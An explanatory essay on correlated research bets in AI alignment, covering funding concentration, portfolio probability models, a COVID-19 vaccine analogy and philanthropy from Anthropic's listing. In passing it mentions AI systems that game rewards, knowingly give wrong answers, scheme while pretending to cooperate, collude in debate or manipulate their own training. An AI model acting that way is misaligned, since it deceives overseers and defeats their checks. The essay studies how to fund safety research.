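# Correlated research bets in AI alignment: concentrated funding, lab employment and the case for a diverse portfolio

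## The argument that alignment research could fail all at once

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious unintended harm. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release of February 2026, similarly defines it as the effort to steer advanced systems so that they reliably act as people intend. Much of this research is meant for systems more capable than any that exist yet, so researchers have to choose methods before they know what those systems will be like. Each choice therefore depends on a guess about those systems. If most of the field has made the same guess and it is wrong, most of the field's work could fail together.

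Alignment research deals mainly with misalignment, which is only one part of AI safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people at most kinds of mental work. It separates misuse, where a user wants to cause harm, from misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It puts accidents and the side effects of competition between many actors in further groups. One of its examples of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, and whose human overseers do not spot the errors.

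Much alignment research happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each run several safety teams, which can experiment on models that outsiders may never see. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, university groups, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also do this research. People from all these places met in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports a high level of agreement about priorities among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. That agreement is more reassuring if the contributors reached their views separately than if they reached them through the same employers and funders. They agreed mostly on which problems matter, and people who agree on that can still bet on very different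 solutions.

The labs pay for their own teams. Elsewhere, much of the money is philanthropic. The largest source "by far", according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Governments also contribute, sometimes together with companies. UK AISI's Alignment Project pooled more than £27 million from public bodies, foundations and firms, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. But applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, according to the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

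### Agendas and the assumptions under them

Researchers in the field mostly work within an agenda, a line of work with its own problem, methods and account of how success would reduce risk. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, has entries for dozens of them. Three give an idea of the range:

- Training on feedback: people, or other AI systems, rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards answers that earn high ratings.
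- Interpretability: researchers examine the internal workings of a trained model to find out what produces its behaviour.
- Mathematical theory of agents, often called agent foundations: researchers look for exact definitions of notions such as agency and optimisation, on which a plan for aligning a far more capable system could build.

Each of these approaches can produce good papers for years and still fail to make a dangerous system safe when someone needs it to. Whether it succeeds depends on claims about the world that researchers cannot yet check. Training on feedback needs raters who can recognise a good answer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that a person who cannot tell whether a statement is true cannot reliably reward the system for making true ones. We should expect raters to be in this position once systems know much more than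 they do. Dung and Mai add that some interpretability methods might fail if the behaviours that matter for safety have no stable counterpart inside the model. A theory of agents that describes a single unified agent may tell us little about the first very capable systems if they turn out to be loose assemblies of parts.

Some of these claims underlie only one agenda, while others, called shared assumptions, underlie several. A research bet is the money and working time that someone puts into an agenda whose success is uncertain. A portfolio is the set of bets held by a funder or a field.

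### An early statement of the portfolio view

The idea of judging alignment research as a portfolio is almost as old as the modern field. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that research on the safety of future systems is speculative because nobody knows their design, algorithms or objectives. She therefore thought it particularly important that different teams work from different assumptions. Some of the work would turn out to be useless, but at least one team would be more likely to be right.

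Most of the post maps where researchers' assumptions differ, mainly about how closely future AI will resemble present AI. Researchers who assume a close resemblance expect today's problems to reappear in worse forms (a system that games its reward now will game it more cleverly later) and solutions to carry over to some degree, so it makes sense for them to experiment on current systems. Those who don't assume it have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles or look for safer designs. Krakovna added that experiments on current systems can teach general lessons even if future systems are different. She also mapped differences over how abstractly to state a safety problem, whether to write a goal down or have the system learn it from data, and whether to expect one unified system or many separately trained modules. The modular case seemed neglected to her, with most of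 the work on its safety coming from one person, Eric Drexler.

Krakovna called the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then working on the mathematical foundations of agents, "somewhat controversial". She still thought it quite useful, because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. On her view, a funder who thinks MIRI's approach is less likely to succeed than a lab's might still want somebody to pursue it because of what it adds to the bets already in place. She advised grantmakers to keep bringing in researchers with different backgrounds, and mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality filter.

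The post is short, and Krakovna offered her placement of research groups on the map as a tentative impression. It contains no estimate of how likely any assumption is or of what it would take to cover one more. Her argument therefore depends heavily on which assumptions count as "reasonable", since the aim is to cover the space of possible reasonable assumptions. People who disagree about MIRI tend to disagree about exactly that. On her account, the field as a whole has to be varied, but each group does not have to spread its own effort. Krakovna herself is a core contributor to Google DeepMind's 2025 approach, which leans towards methods that fit current systems.

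### The argument in five premises

Since 2017 the field has acquired much larger employers and funders, and the worry has taken a more pointed form. It runs as follows.

1. A few funders and a few employers account for most of the money and jobs in alignment research.
2. This concentration narrows the choice of agendas.
3. The agendas that these funders and employers favour share assumptions.
4. If a shared assumption is false, the agendas that rest on it fail together.
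5. Moving some effort to agendas that do without the assumption raises the chance that something works, at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that funders should deliberately pay for such agendas rather than wait for them to come top in an ordinary ranking of proposals.

Premises 3 to 5 would support the conclusion even if every researcher had picked an agenda freely and for good reasons. Premises 1 and 2 affect how much to trust the field's agreement. If several hundred people settled on similar methods because the evidence led them there, their agreement is some sign that the underlying assumptions are true. It is a much weaker sign if they were following the salaries and computing power, and an outsider then has less reason to defer to it.

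Resolution, a nonprofit that former UK AISI chief scientist Geoffrey Irving launched with colleagues in June 2026, bluntly argues that concentration narrows research. Its founders think safety work inside the labs has mostly "collapsed into too few total bets", most of which rely on experiments alone. They add that researchers who join a lab with a promise of freedom to try something else may still find it hard to avoid urgent near-term work. The founders were recruiting and raising money when they wrote this, so they had a reason to put it strongly, but Irving had also worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, which makes their description harder to dismiss.

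Coefficient Giving later awarded Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for a programme that mixes theory with experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving is the organisation's only funder at the start. A dominant funder can therefore widen the range of research with a single decision, so concentrated funding does not necessarily mean narrow research. However, that variety depends on one funder continuing to want it.

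One shared assumption, on which Google DeepMind openly relies, is that AI progress is continuous. Shah and colleagues expect no large sudden jumps in general capability as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Developers could then test their methods on each generation of systems and catch flawed assumptions before the next one arrives. Work by Dung and Mai suggests what could happen if progress is not continuous. They compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged extreme or sudden growth in capability to be a potential problem for most of the techniques. For instance, where one AI system supervises another, the supervisor may be too weak to judge a successor that is suddenly far ahead of it. Their analysis is theoretical and, by their own description, exploratory, but it shows how a single fact about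 the world could defeat techniques that look quite different.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the failures are correlated. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard. Their example concerns safeguards on the same AI system, but the arithmetic also applies to research agendas if only one needs to succeed. Real agendas are neither fully independent nor certain to fail together.

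A shared assumption can also make people too confident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) discusses this problem for a future in which AI agents do much of the research. Several papers might each conclude that the next AI system is unlikely to be scheming, that is, pretending to cooperate while covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If all of them depend on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, and that theory might be wrong, the true risk is much higher than it would seem to someone who counted the papers as separate pieces of evidence. Human researchers can make the same mistake, and a field in this position could lose its main agendas and be late to notice.

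OpenAI, whose own methods are the ones in question, has supported the idea behind the fifth premise. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its February 2026 announcement of a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, argued for funding research that would still matter if today's dominant methods do not scale as expected, and used the word "uncorrelated" for the outside work the company hoped to see. So the principle is not very controversial, and most of the disagreement is about the words "at an acceptable cost".

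A new agenda takes people and money from an old one. It can also avoid the shared assumption and succeed as research, yet protect nobody because no developer uses the result. Dung and Mai's example is Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. On their analysis, it avoids several of the failure conditions that other techniques share, but for the foreseeable future such systems would probably be much less capable than ordinary ones, so a lab afraid of falling behind would be unlikely to switch.

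The argument needs only a modest chance that the shared assumption is false, if the harm would be very large. It also requires that the alternative have some real prospect of working if the assumption fails, since an agenda that is merely different adds nothing to the portfolio.

The opposing view is that alignment research is a small field that may have only a few years, so it should put its best people and most of its money behind its best ideas. Shah and colleagues accept that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but find it unclear that these will be ready in time, and they prioritise methods that developers can quickly add to current systems. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving likewise expects to keep turning down even good proposals to prioritise what it considers its most important bets.

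## What makes two research bets correlated

Two bets are correlated if they are more likely to fail together than they would be if their outcomes were independent. Suppose that agendas A and B each have an 80% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If the chance is higher than that, the bets are correlated, and A's failure should lower our hopes for B. If it is lower, the bets are negatively correlated, and A's failure should raise our hopes for B.

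An estimate of how correlated two bets are depends partly on what the person making it doubts. If two agendas both need the same assumption to be true, a researcher who is sure of the assumption has no reason to think it makes them correlated. A funder who doubts the assumption does have a reason, even if the funder and the researcher agree about everything else in the projects.

### Topic, funder and agreement

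Projects on similar topics are often correlated, but topic is an unreliable guide to correlation. According to Dung and Mai, for example, training on human feedback shares an assumption with debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Both need judging an answer to be substantially easier than producing one. If it isn't, both end up rewarding bad answers, so the two agendas are correlated, even though they can look like rivals because debate is meant to help where a person cannot rate an answer unaided. The correlation is only partial, because a system that hides its real goals during training could defeat ordinary feedback, while debate might expose it.

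Debate also closely resembles iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier parts, AI systems solve the parts, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result. Both methods extend human supervision beyond what one person could check, and some researchers class debate as a form of amplification. Their main weaknesses differ, though. Amplification may require too much human work, since a person has to break up every task, while debate may fail because the judge cannot follow the argument or because the debaters collude. With either method, good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai are inconsistent about whether amplification is also vulnerable to deception and collusion. They describe both as possible problems in their text but list neither as a problem for amplification in their summary table.

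One foundation can fund two agendas that rest on opposite assumptions, so sharing a funder is different from being correlated. The foundation can still make both fail together by cutting their budgets in the same year, but that problem has a different remedy. In *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, Conter and Ion (2025) found both problems in drug development. Companies increasingly cited lack of funding as the reason for ending a project, most often when raising money from shareholders was expensive. Drug programmes also increasingly pursued the same biological targets, which made their approval outcomes more correlated. New investors would help with the first problem but would do little about the second if they liked the same targets.

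Whether researchers agree is a separate question from whether their bets are correlated. Two teams can agree that an assumption is true when only one of them needs it, and teams that disagree about methods can all depend on the same bad evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes the second problem in groups of AI agents that have to approve a decision jointly. If the agents all read the same faulty data, using different models or having the agents debate does not remove the common failure. Research groups with very different methods would have the same problem if they all relied on one flawed test of whether a system is safe.

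Comparing agendas two at a time can also miss a dependence, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes for research papers. In a contrived example, agenda A works exactly when some fact X is true, B when Y is true, and C when only one of X and Y is true. If X and Y are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, any two of these agendas are independent. But all three fail together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth for three fully independent agendas. The same paper warns that dependence can appear suddenly. For example, many results may assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, and they would all become unreliable at once if the next model could.

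### A model with one shared assumption

The simplest useful model has N agendas that all need the same assumption. It holds with probability q. If it is false, every agenda fails. If it is true, each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one success is enough to solve the problem. The chance that all N fail even though the assumption holds is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

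q × (1 − (1 − p)^N).

Suppose ten agendas share an assumption that has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda independently has a 30% chance of success. If it is false, they all fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^10), or 58%. Each agenda taken alone has an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3), and ten independent agendas with that same chance would give 1 − 0.82^10, or 86%. The shared assumption therefore triples the chance that all ten fail, from 14% to 42%.

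This is easy to overlook when comparing the agendas in pairs, because a weak correlation does much more damage across ten agendas than between two. Learning that one agenda had failed would raise the chance that another fails only from 82% to 85%. The correlation coefficient between any two is about 0.15, on a scale where 1 means that they always succeed or fail together.

Suppose a funder can pay for one more agenda. An eleventh that relies on the same assumption adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Even an unlimited number would add only 1.7 points, because the total can never exceed the 60% chance that the assumption holds. An agenda that does not need the assumption adds 2.1 points, even if its own chance of success is just 5%. It can help in the 42% of cases where the other ten fail. An eleventh agenda that shares the assumption can help only when the assumption holds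 and the other ten still fail, which happens in less than 2% of cases.

An agenda designed for a world in which the assumption is false could do better still. If it has the same 5% chance overall but works only in that world, it never succeeds when the others do, so it adds the full 5 percentage points. Similar cases may be fairly common in basic research. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) notes that there is sometimes only one right approach and nobody knows in advance which it is.

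The result depends heavily on the numbers. The table compares the case above with one where the assumption is 90% likely and p is 0.2, so each agenda still has an 18% chance by itself.

| | Assumption 60% likely | Assumption 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with ten agendas that need it | 58% | 80% |
| Gain from an eleventh that needs it | 0.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Gain from a 5% agenda that does not | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |

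So two funders who accept the same model can rank the same two proposals in opposite order because they disagree about q. The ranking also depends on how many agendas are already under way. With q at 0.6, a funder starting from nothing should fund six agendas that need the assumption before the 5% outsider becomes the better choice.

The least realistic part of the model is probably that a false assumption ruins every agenda completely. Suppose instead that each of the ten keeps a 3% chance of succeeding when the assumption is false. An eleventh then adds 1.4 points and the outsider 1.6, so most of the outsider's advantage is gone. The case for the outsider therefore needs more than a doubtful assumption. The existing agendas also have to be close to worthless without it, and that is harder to establish. (Which assumptions the main alignment agendas share is a matter for a later section.)

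### When one success is not enough

One success is enough if each agenda could produce a method that keeps systems safe without the others. Likewise, one working safeguard is enough if the safeguards back each other up. But a plan may need several results at once, such as a way to train a system to be honest and a reliable way to test whether the training worked. Correlated and independent agendas then compare differently, as the same ten agendas illustrate.

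| Successes needed out of ten | Shared assumption | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 58% | 86% |
| At least two | 51% | 56% |
| At least three | 37% | 26% |

If the plan needs three successes, the correlated agendas are the better set. Both sets produce 1.8 successes on average, but the correlated ones produce none when the assumption is false and three on average when it is true. The independent ones rarely produce three or more.

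The extreme case is a plan in which every part has to work. If a plan has two parts, each with an 18% chance of working, it succeeds 5.4% of the time when both rest on the same assumption and 3.2% of the time when they are independent, because each separate assumption is another way for the plan to fail. A funder should therefore prefer the parts of a single plan to share assumptions, and look for variety between rival plans.

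Correlation doesn't change the average benefit if benefits add up, so that two successes are worth twice as much as one. Ten agendas with an 18% chance each yield 1.8 successes on average whether or not they are correlated, and an eleventh with the same chance is worth more than an agenda from outside the group with a 5% chance. Some alignment work is probably like this. A method that makes today's systems slightly less likely to mislead their users is useful whether or not other projects succeed, and its benefits add to theirs. Preventing one particular catastrophe is closer to the case where a single adequate method is enough.

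### Why a donor with linear values may still diversify

People often borrow the argument for uncorrelated bets from finance. One example is *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The post describes a hypothetical share that each year has a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless. Its expected return is enormous, but an investor who puts everything into it year after year will almost certainly be ruined within a century. Returns in finance multiply, so one total loss wipes out all the earlier gains.

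A commenter on the post objected that this mostly does not apply to charity. An investor can reinvest a profit, but the benefit of a successful grant goes to the people it helps and usually does not fund the next grant. A donor for whom saving 200 lives is exactly twice as good as saving 100 gains nothing from reducing variance, so they should choose the bets with the highest expected value, regardless of correlation.

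The objection works against the argument from compounding, except for grants meant to increase a movement's own resources. However, it leaves the research case untouched, because it assumes that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values. For two agendas of which one success is enough, the chance of solving the problem is

P(A succeeds) + P(B succeeds) − P(both succeed).

The last term is there because the second success adds nothing. If each agenda's own odds stay fixed and double successes become rarer, the chance of at least one success goes up. Even a risk-neutral donor would want this. Dasgupta and Maskin's model is built on the same point. Society in the model is risk-neutral and benefits only from the better of two research results, so lower correlation is a pure gain as long as each project's own prospects stay the same. They also assume that unusual projects cost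 more, so the best portfolio is less varied than it could be.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) takes an old example from the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force buying fighter aircraft diversifies purely to save money. Each prototype costs $10 million and shows whether its design is good or bad. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million, and finishing a bad one costs another $100 million. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The expected total is $90 million with one prototype and $88 million with two, even though the air force will abandon one of the two, because the chance that both are bad is only 36%. Building two prototypes also cuts the expected time from 58 months to 51.

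The money saved depends on the designs being nearly independent. If the chance that both are bad rises from 36% to 40%, two prototypes cost as much as one. Scherer also points out that the air force could test up to three designs one after another and abandon the bad ones, an option Nelson left out. This would have an expected cost of about $80 million but take almost 66 months. A funder of alignment research could likewise back one approach at a time, if its failure became clear early enough to try the next. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought that parallel work was most clearly justified for large technical advances, when the best approach was very uncertain and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

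Donors can also care about correlation because the harm they want to prevent is nonlinear. A commenter from Founders Pledge, which runs a climate fund, wrote under *Uncorrelated Bets* that the organisation looks for negatively correlated bets because climate damage is nonlinear. It supports approaches that would matter more if others failed, such as removing carbon from the air in case emissions do not fall quickly enough.

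The range of research matters across the whole field, so a donor who is small compared with the field can still give everything to whichever agenda adds most to that range. A funder large enough to change the range noticeably has to spread its money, because each grant lowers the value of the next one like it.

### The COVID-19 vaccine portfolio

Governments faced a real version of this problem in 2020, when they had to decide which vaccines to build factories for before the trials had finished. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, modelled the choice. In their model a candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels:

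- COVID-19 vaccines in general, where they put the chance of no fatal problem at 0.9.
- The platform, meaning the underlying technology. They used 0.8 for established platforms such as inactivated virus, 0.6 for RNA and 0.4 for DNA.
- The subcategory within the platform, at 0.8.
- The individual candidate, from 0.14 before human trials to 0.5 in the last phase of trials.

A failure at one of the upper levels makes every candidate below it fail too, so each of these levels works like a shared assumption. A failure at the lowest level affects only one candidate. For example, the developers of the University of Queensland's vaccine abandoned it because it produced antibodies that could make a standard HIV test come out positive, but this didn't harm other candidates. The economists set their probabilities by asking experts and consulting records of earlier vaccine development, but alignment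 researchers have no comparable record.

Their figures imply that a candidate with a lower chance of success can be the better purchase. Suppose a government has already backed an inactivated-virus vaccine in the last phase of trials, which has a 28.8% chance of success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5). Adding a second one from the same subcategory, with the same odds, raises the chance of at least one success by 14.4 points. Adding an RNA candidate at the same stage instead raises it by 14.7 points, even though that candidate has only a 21.6% chance alone, because a problem with inactivated vaccines would not affect it. The difference is tiny, but ranking the candidates individually would have put the RNA vaccine clearly behind.

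For the United States, Ahuja and colleagues calculated that the best portfolio would contain 27 candidates. Returns diminished quickly, and half the ideal budget would have produced expected benefits of $109 per person worldwide, compared with $137 for the full budget. When they increased the correlation within subcategories, the best number rose to 30. It is unclear how much of this change is due to correlation, because they also halved the failure rate of individual candidates to offset the extra correlation, which seems to have made success more likely overall. In the new portfolio, 27% of the capacity that the United States paid for would be expected to succeed, up from 21%.

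The pandemic did not test diversification much. Several vaccines worked, including the RNA ones, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledged in early 2021 that variety had not been critical so far. They estimated that the capacity they recommended would have let the United States finish vaccinating in March 2021 instead of that summer, but this gain comes from buying more doses sooner, whatever the mix. They could not tell whether the successes were luck or whether they had underestimated either the candidates' odds or the correlation between them. One good outcome is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because strongly correlated bets tend to succeed together as well as fail together.

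## How concentrated the money and the jobs are

The first premise is that a few funders and a few employers account for most of the money and jobs. This is clearly true of philanthropic money, mostly because of one funder. Whether it is true of jobs depends on who counts as an alignment researcher. By plausible counts, the frontier labs employ between about a seventh and about half of the field.

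### Measuring the concentration of funding

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share, but it ignores everyone else. A funder with half the money is in a very different position if a single rival has the other half than if fifty small donors do. Economists therefore often square every funder's share and add up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if one funder provides everything and 1/n if n funders provide equal amounts. It is also the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal funders that would give the same H. For example, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give H = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which is as concentrated as a field with about 2.2 equal funders. Small shares add very little to H once squared, so leaving out a few small donors barely changes it.

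Manifund's summer 2026 funder bulletin has the figures for such a calculation. After Coefficient Giving, the main entries are Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI; Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. Two of the small funders have only one annual figure, which the table uses for both years.

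| | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Six smaller funders together | $29M | $63M |
| **Total** | **$554M** | **$1,793M** |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.54 | 0.37 |
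| Equivalent number of equal funders | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Both years are far above 0.18, the level at which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

The fall in concentration between 2025 and 2026 is less certain than the level. It depends almost entirely on Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic raising their combined giving from $90 million to $700 million. If they repeated their 2025 giving, Coefficient Giving's share would rise to 85%. The forecasts for them are rough. Longview's doubles what it moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be 65%, and the field would have the equivalent of 2.1 equal funders.

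The totals also cover much more than alignment research. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made a little over $140 million of grants in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024. Roughly two thirds of Coefficient Giving's $400 million therefore went to other things, such as policy work. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Most of the other totals do not separate technical work from the rest, so money for alignment research alone could be more or less concentrated than the table shows.

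Other problems with the figures could make Coefficient Giving's share look too low or too high. The $400 million includes only grants that Coefficient Giving has published, and another $100 million of unpublished ones would raise its 2025 share to 76%. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Lightcone Commons, one of the six smaller funders, gets part of its money from Tallinn and part from Moskovitz, so it is hardly a separate source. The table leaves out governments and the labs' own spending. If the labs spent, say, $600 million a year on their safety teams, counting this would lower Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 total from 56% to 42%, but the labs would be large funders themselves.

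### Why estimates of Coefficient Giving's share differ

Another rough estimate for 2026 puts philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion, of which $1.2 billion (75%) comes from Coefficient Giving. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving is similar, but its figure for all other donors is almost $800 million, about twice the $400 million in this estimate. The lower estimate uses a somewhat stricter definition of AI safety. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic would explain most of the gap, though the estimate may have excluded different funding.

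In an earlier estimate, from January 2025, someone who had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund attributed more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give on Coefficient Giving's advice. They also said that the organisations Good Ventures supports often get about 80% of their budgets from it. The two figures are consistent. For example, if a funder provides 55% of the money in a field but supports only organisations that make up 70% of the field's spending, it provides 79% of what those organisations spend. The same person guessed that organisations in categories Good Ventures had stopped funding could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money.

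The money is less concentrated among donors than among the organisations that choose the grants. In a conversation at Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, Tuna said that Coefficient Giving had directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and herself. That is about a fifth of its giving across all causes. These other donors make Coefficient Giving less likely to lose its whole budget at once, but they do much less to diversify judgement, because the same staff recommend the grants.

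In late November 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had only three grant investigators, and one of their former colleagues estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Funding for small grants is less concentrated. Manifund, which lets independent regrantors make quick decisions, made 234 grants in 2025 with $6 million, about $26,000 each. Coefficient Giving published 226, averaging $1.8 million. So a researcher who needs a few months' salary has more places to ask than you would expect from the 72% figure, while someone who wants to start a research organisation has very few.

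Coefficient Giving doesn't dispute any of this. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it conceded in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and urged other funders to correct its blind spots. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that by late summer the organisation had spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025. It was on course to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026. Its share could fall while its budget grows, but only if other donors' giving grows faster.

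### The money from Anthropic's listing

Those donors may soon appear. Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November 2026 at a listing price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate sources of charitable money. The values below use the listing price.

| Source | Approximate value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge by the seven founders to give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Not legally binding; shares locked up for as long as a year |
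| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Company has contributed the shares; no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $66 billion | Many employees unable to sell or give most shares until spring 2027 |

Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. At $83 each, 80% of those shares would be worth $112 billion, compared with about $79 billion at the last private price. In its filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

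The three sources total almost $250 billion. If just 1% of that went to AI safety each year, it would be about $2.5 billion, more than the bulletin expects all funders to give in 2026.

However, very little of the money Anthropic has already committed is for alignment research outside the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company does safety and interpretability research in-house because it has both public and commercial value. It suggests other uses for the new fund, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, using AI's effects on workers as its example. Anthropic's other commitments include $200 million to study and address those effects, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has also given $40 million to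 a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending.

The founders and employees may choose differently. Bradley Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, which has long treated AI risk as a priority. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. The publication Transformer expects alignment research, safety testing and moderate policy work to do well out of these donations, and groups that want to halt AI development to get little. But many effective altruists would rather pay for malaria nets or animal welfare. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that at least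 one founder will soon give to a US government savings programme for children.

One person guessed that about 7% of Anthropic's value would eventually go to AI safety, including the part owned by outside investors who are themselves AI safety donors. At the listing valuation, that is about $100 billion. The person warned others not to defer to the guess, which depends on assumptions such as founders spending 17% of their wealth on good safety work. The guess correctly assumes that the founders own about 10% of the company.

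Whether this money would make funding less concentrated depends on who chooses the grants. Suppose that Anthropic's shareholders add $1 billion a year to the bulletin's 2026 figures. If many of them choose their own grants, Coefficient Giving's share falls to 36%, and the field has the equivalent of 6.5 equal funders. If they all give the money to Coefficient Giving to distribute, its share returns to its 2025 level of 72%. Busy people who have never made a grant would be tempted to do this, and Coefficient Giving invites outside donors to join its funds. Pollard reports that Berger told a public discussion in July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". New donors can also delay the choice for years by putting shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no deadline for paying out the money.

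### Donors who gain and lose together

The sum of squared shares also doesn't measure whether funders' wealth depends on the same assets, and these donors would make that weakness worse. Ten equal funders give a reassuringly low H of 0.10 even if all ten hold their wealth in the same company's stock. If the stock price halves, all ten fortunes halve, and grantees who had spread their fundraising across these funders could lose income from every source in the same year.

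Within days of the listing, a fall in the share price took about $12 billion off the combined value of the benefit fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares. TechCrunch estimated that they were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. Two trading days later the price was $87.64, and Canelakes calculated that the same shares were worth about $144 billion. The difference is more than six times the bulletin's forecast of what funders will spend on AI safety in 2026. Nobody lost a grant because of the fall, since the donors could not yet sell most of the shares, but a lasting fall of that size or more would reduce what they could later give.

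Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving when OpenAI asked it to help analyse a breach by OpenAI's own agents. Coefficient Giving is less exposed to AI valuations than the new donors, since most of its money still comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, but a spokesperson said he and Tuna moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. The labs' own safety teams are exposed too, because a company short of money can cut research at the same time as its shareholders cut their donations.

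Some crashes in AI shares would probably mean slower AI progress, and so less urgent risks. But Anthropic's shares could also fall because a competitor has overtaken it, and then alignment research would be just as urgent and its donors much poorer. This is a reason for donors to sell some of their shares early.

The field suddenly lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Earlier that year, the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of FTX's foundation, had promised large sums to AI safety and other causes that effective altruists favour. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Nonprofits that had counted on promised grants never got them, and some that had already been paid had to return money. One participant recalls that the fund had perhaps doubled the money available for AI safety, and that many people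 had left their jobs to start new projects. After the collapse, more people were competing for roughly the same amount of money as before the fund.

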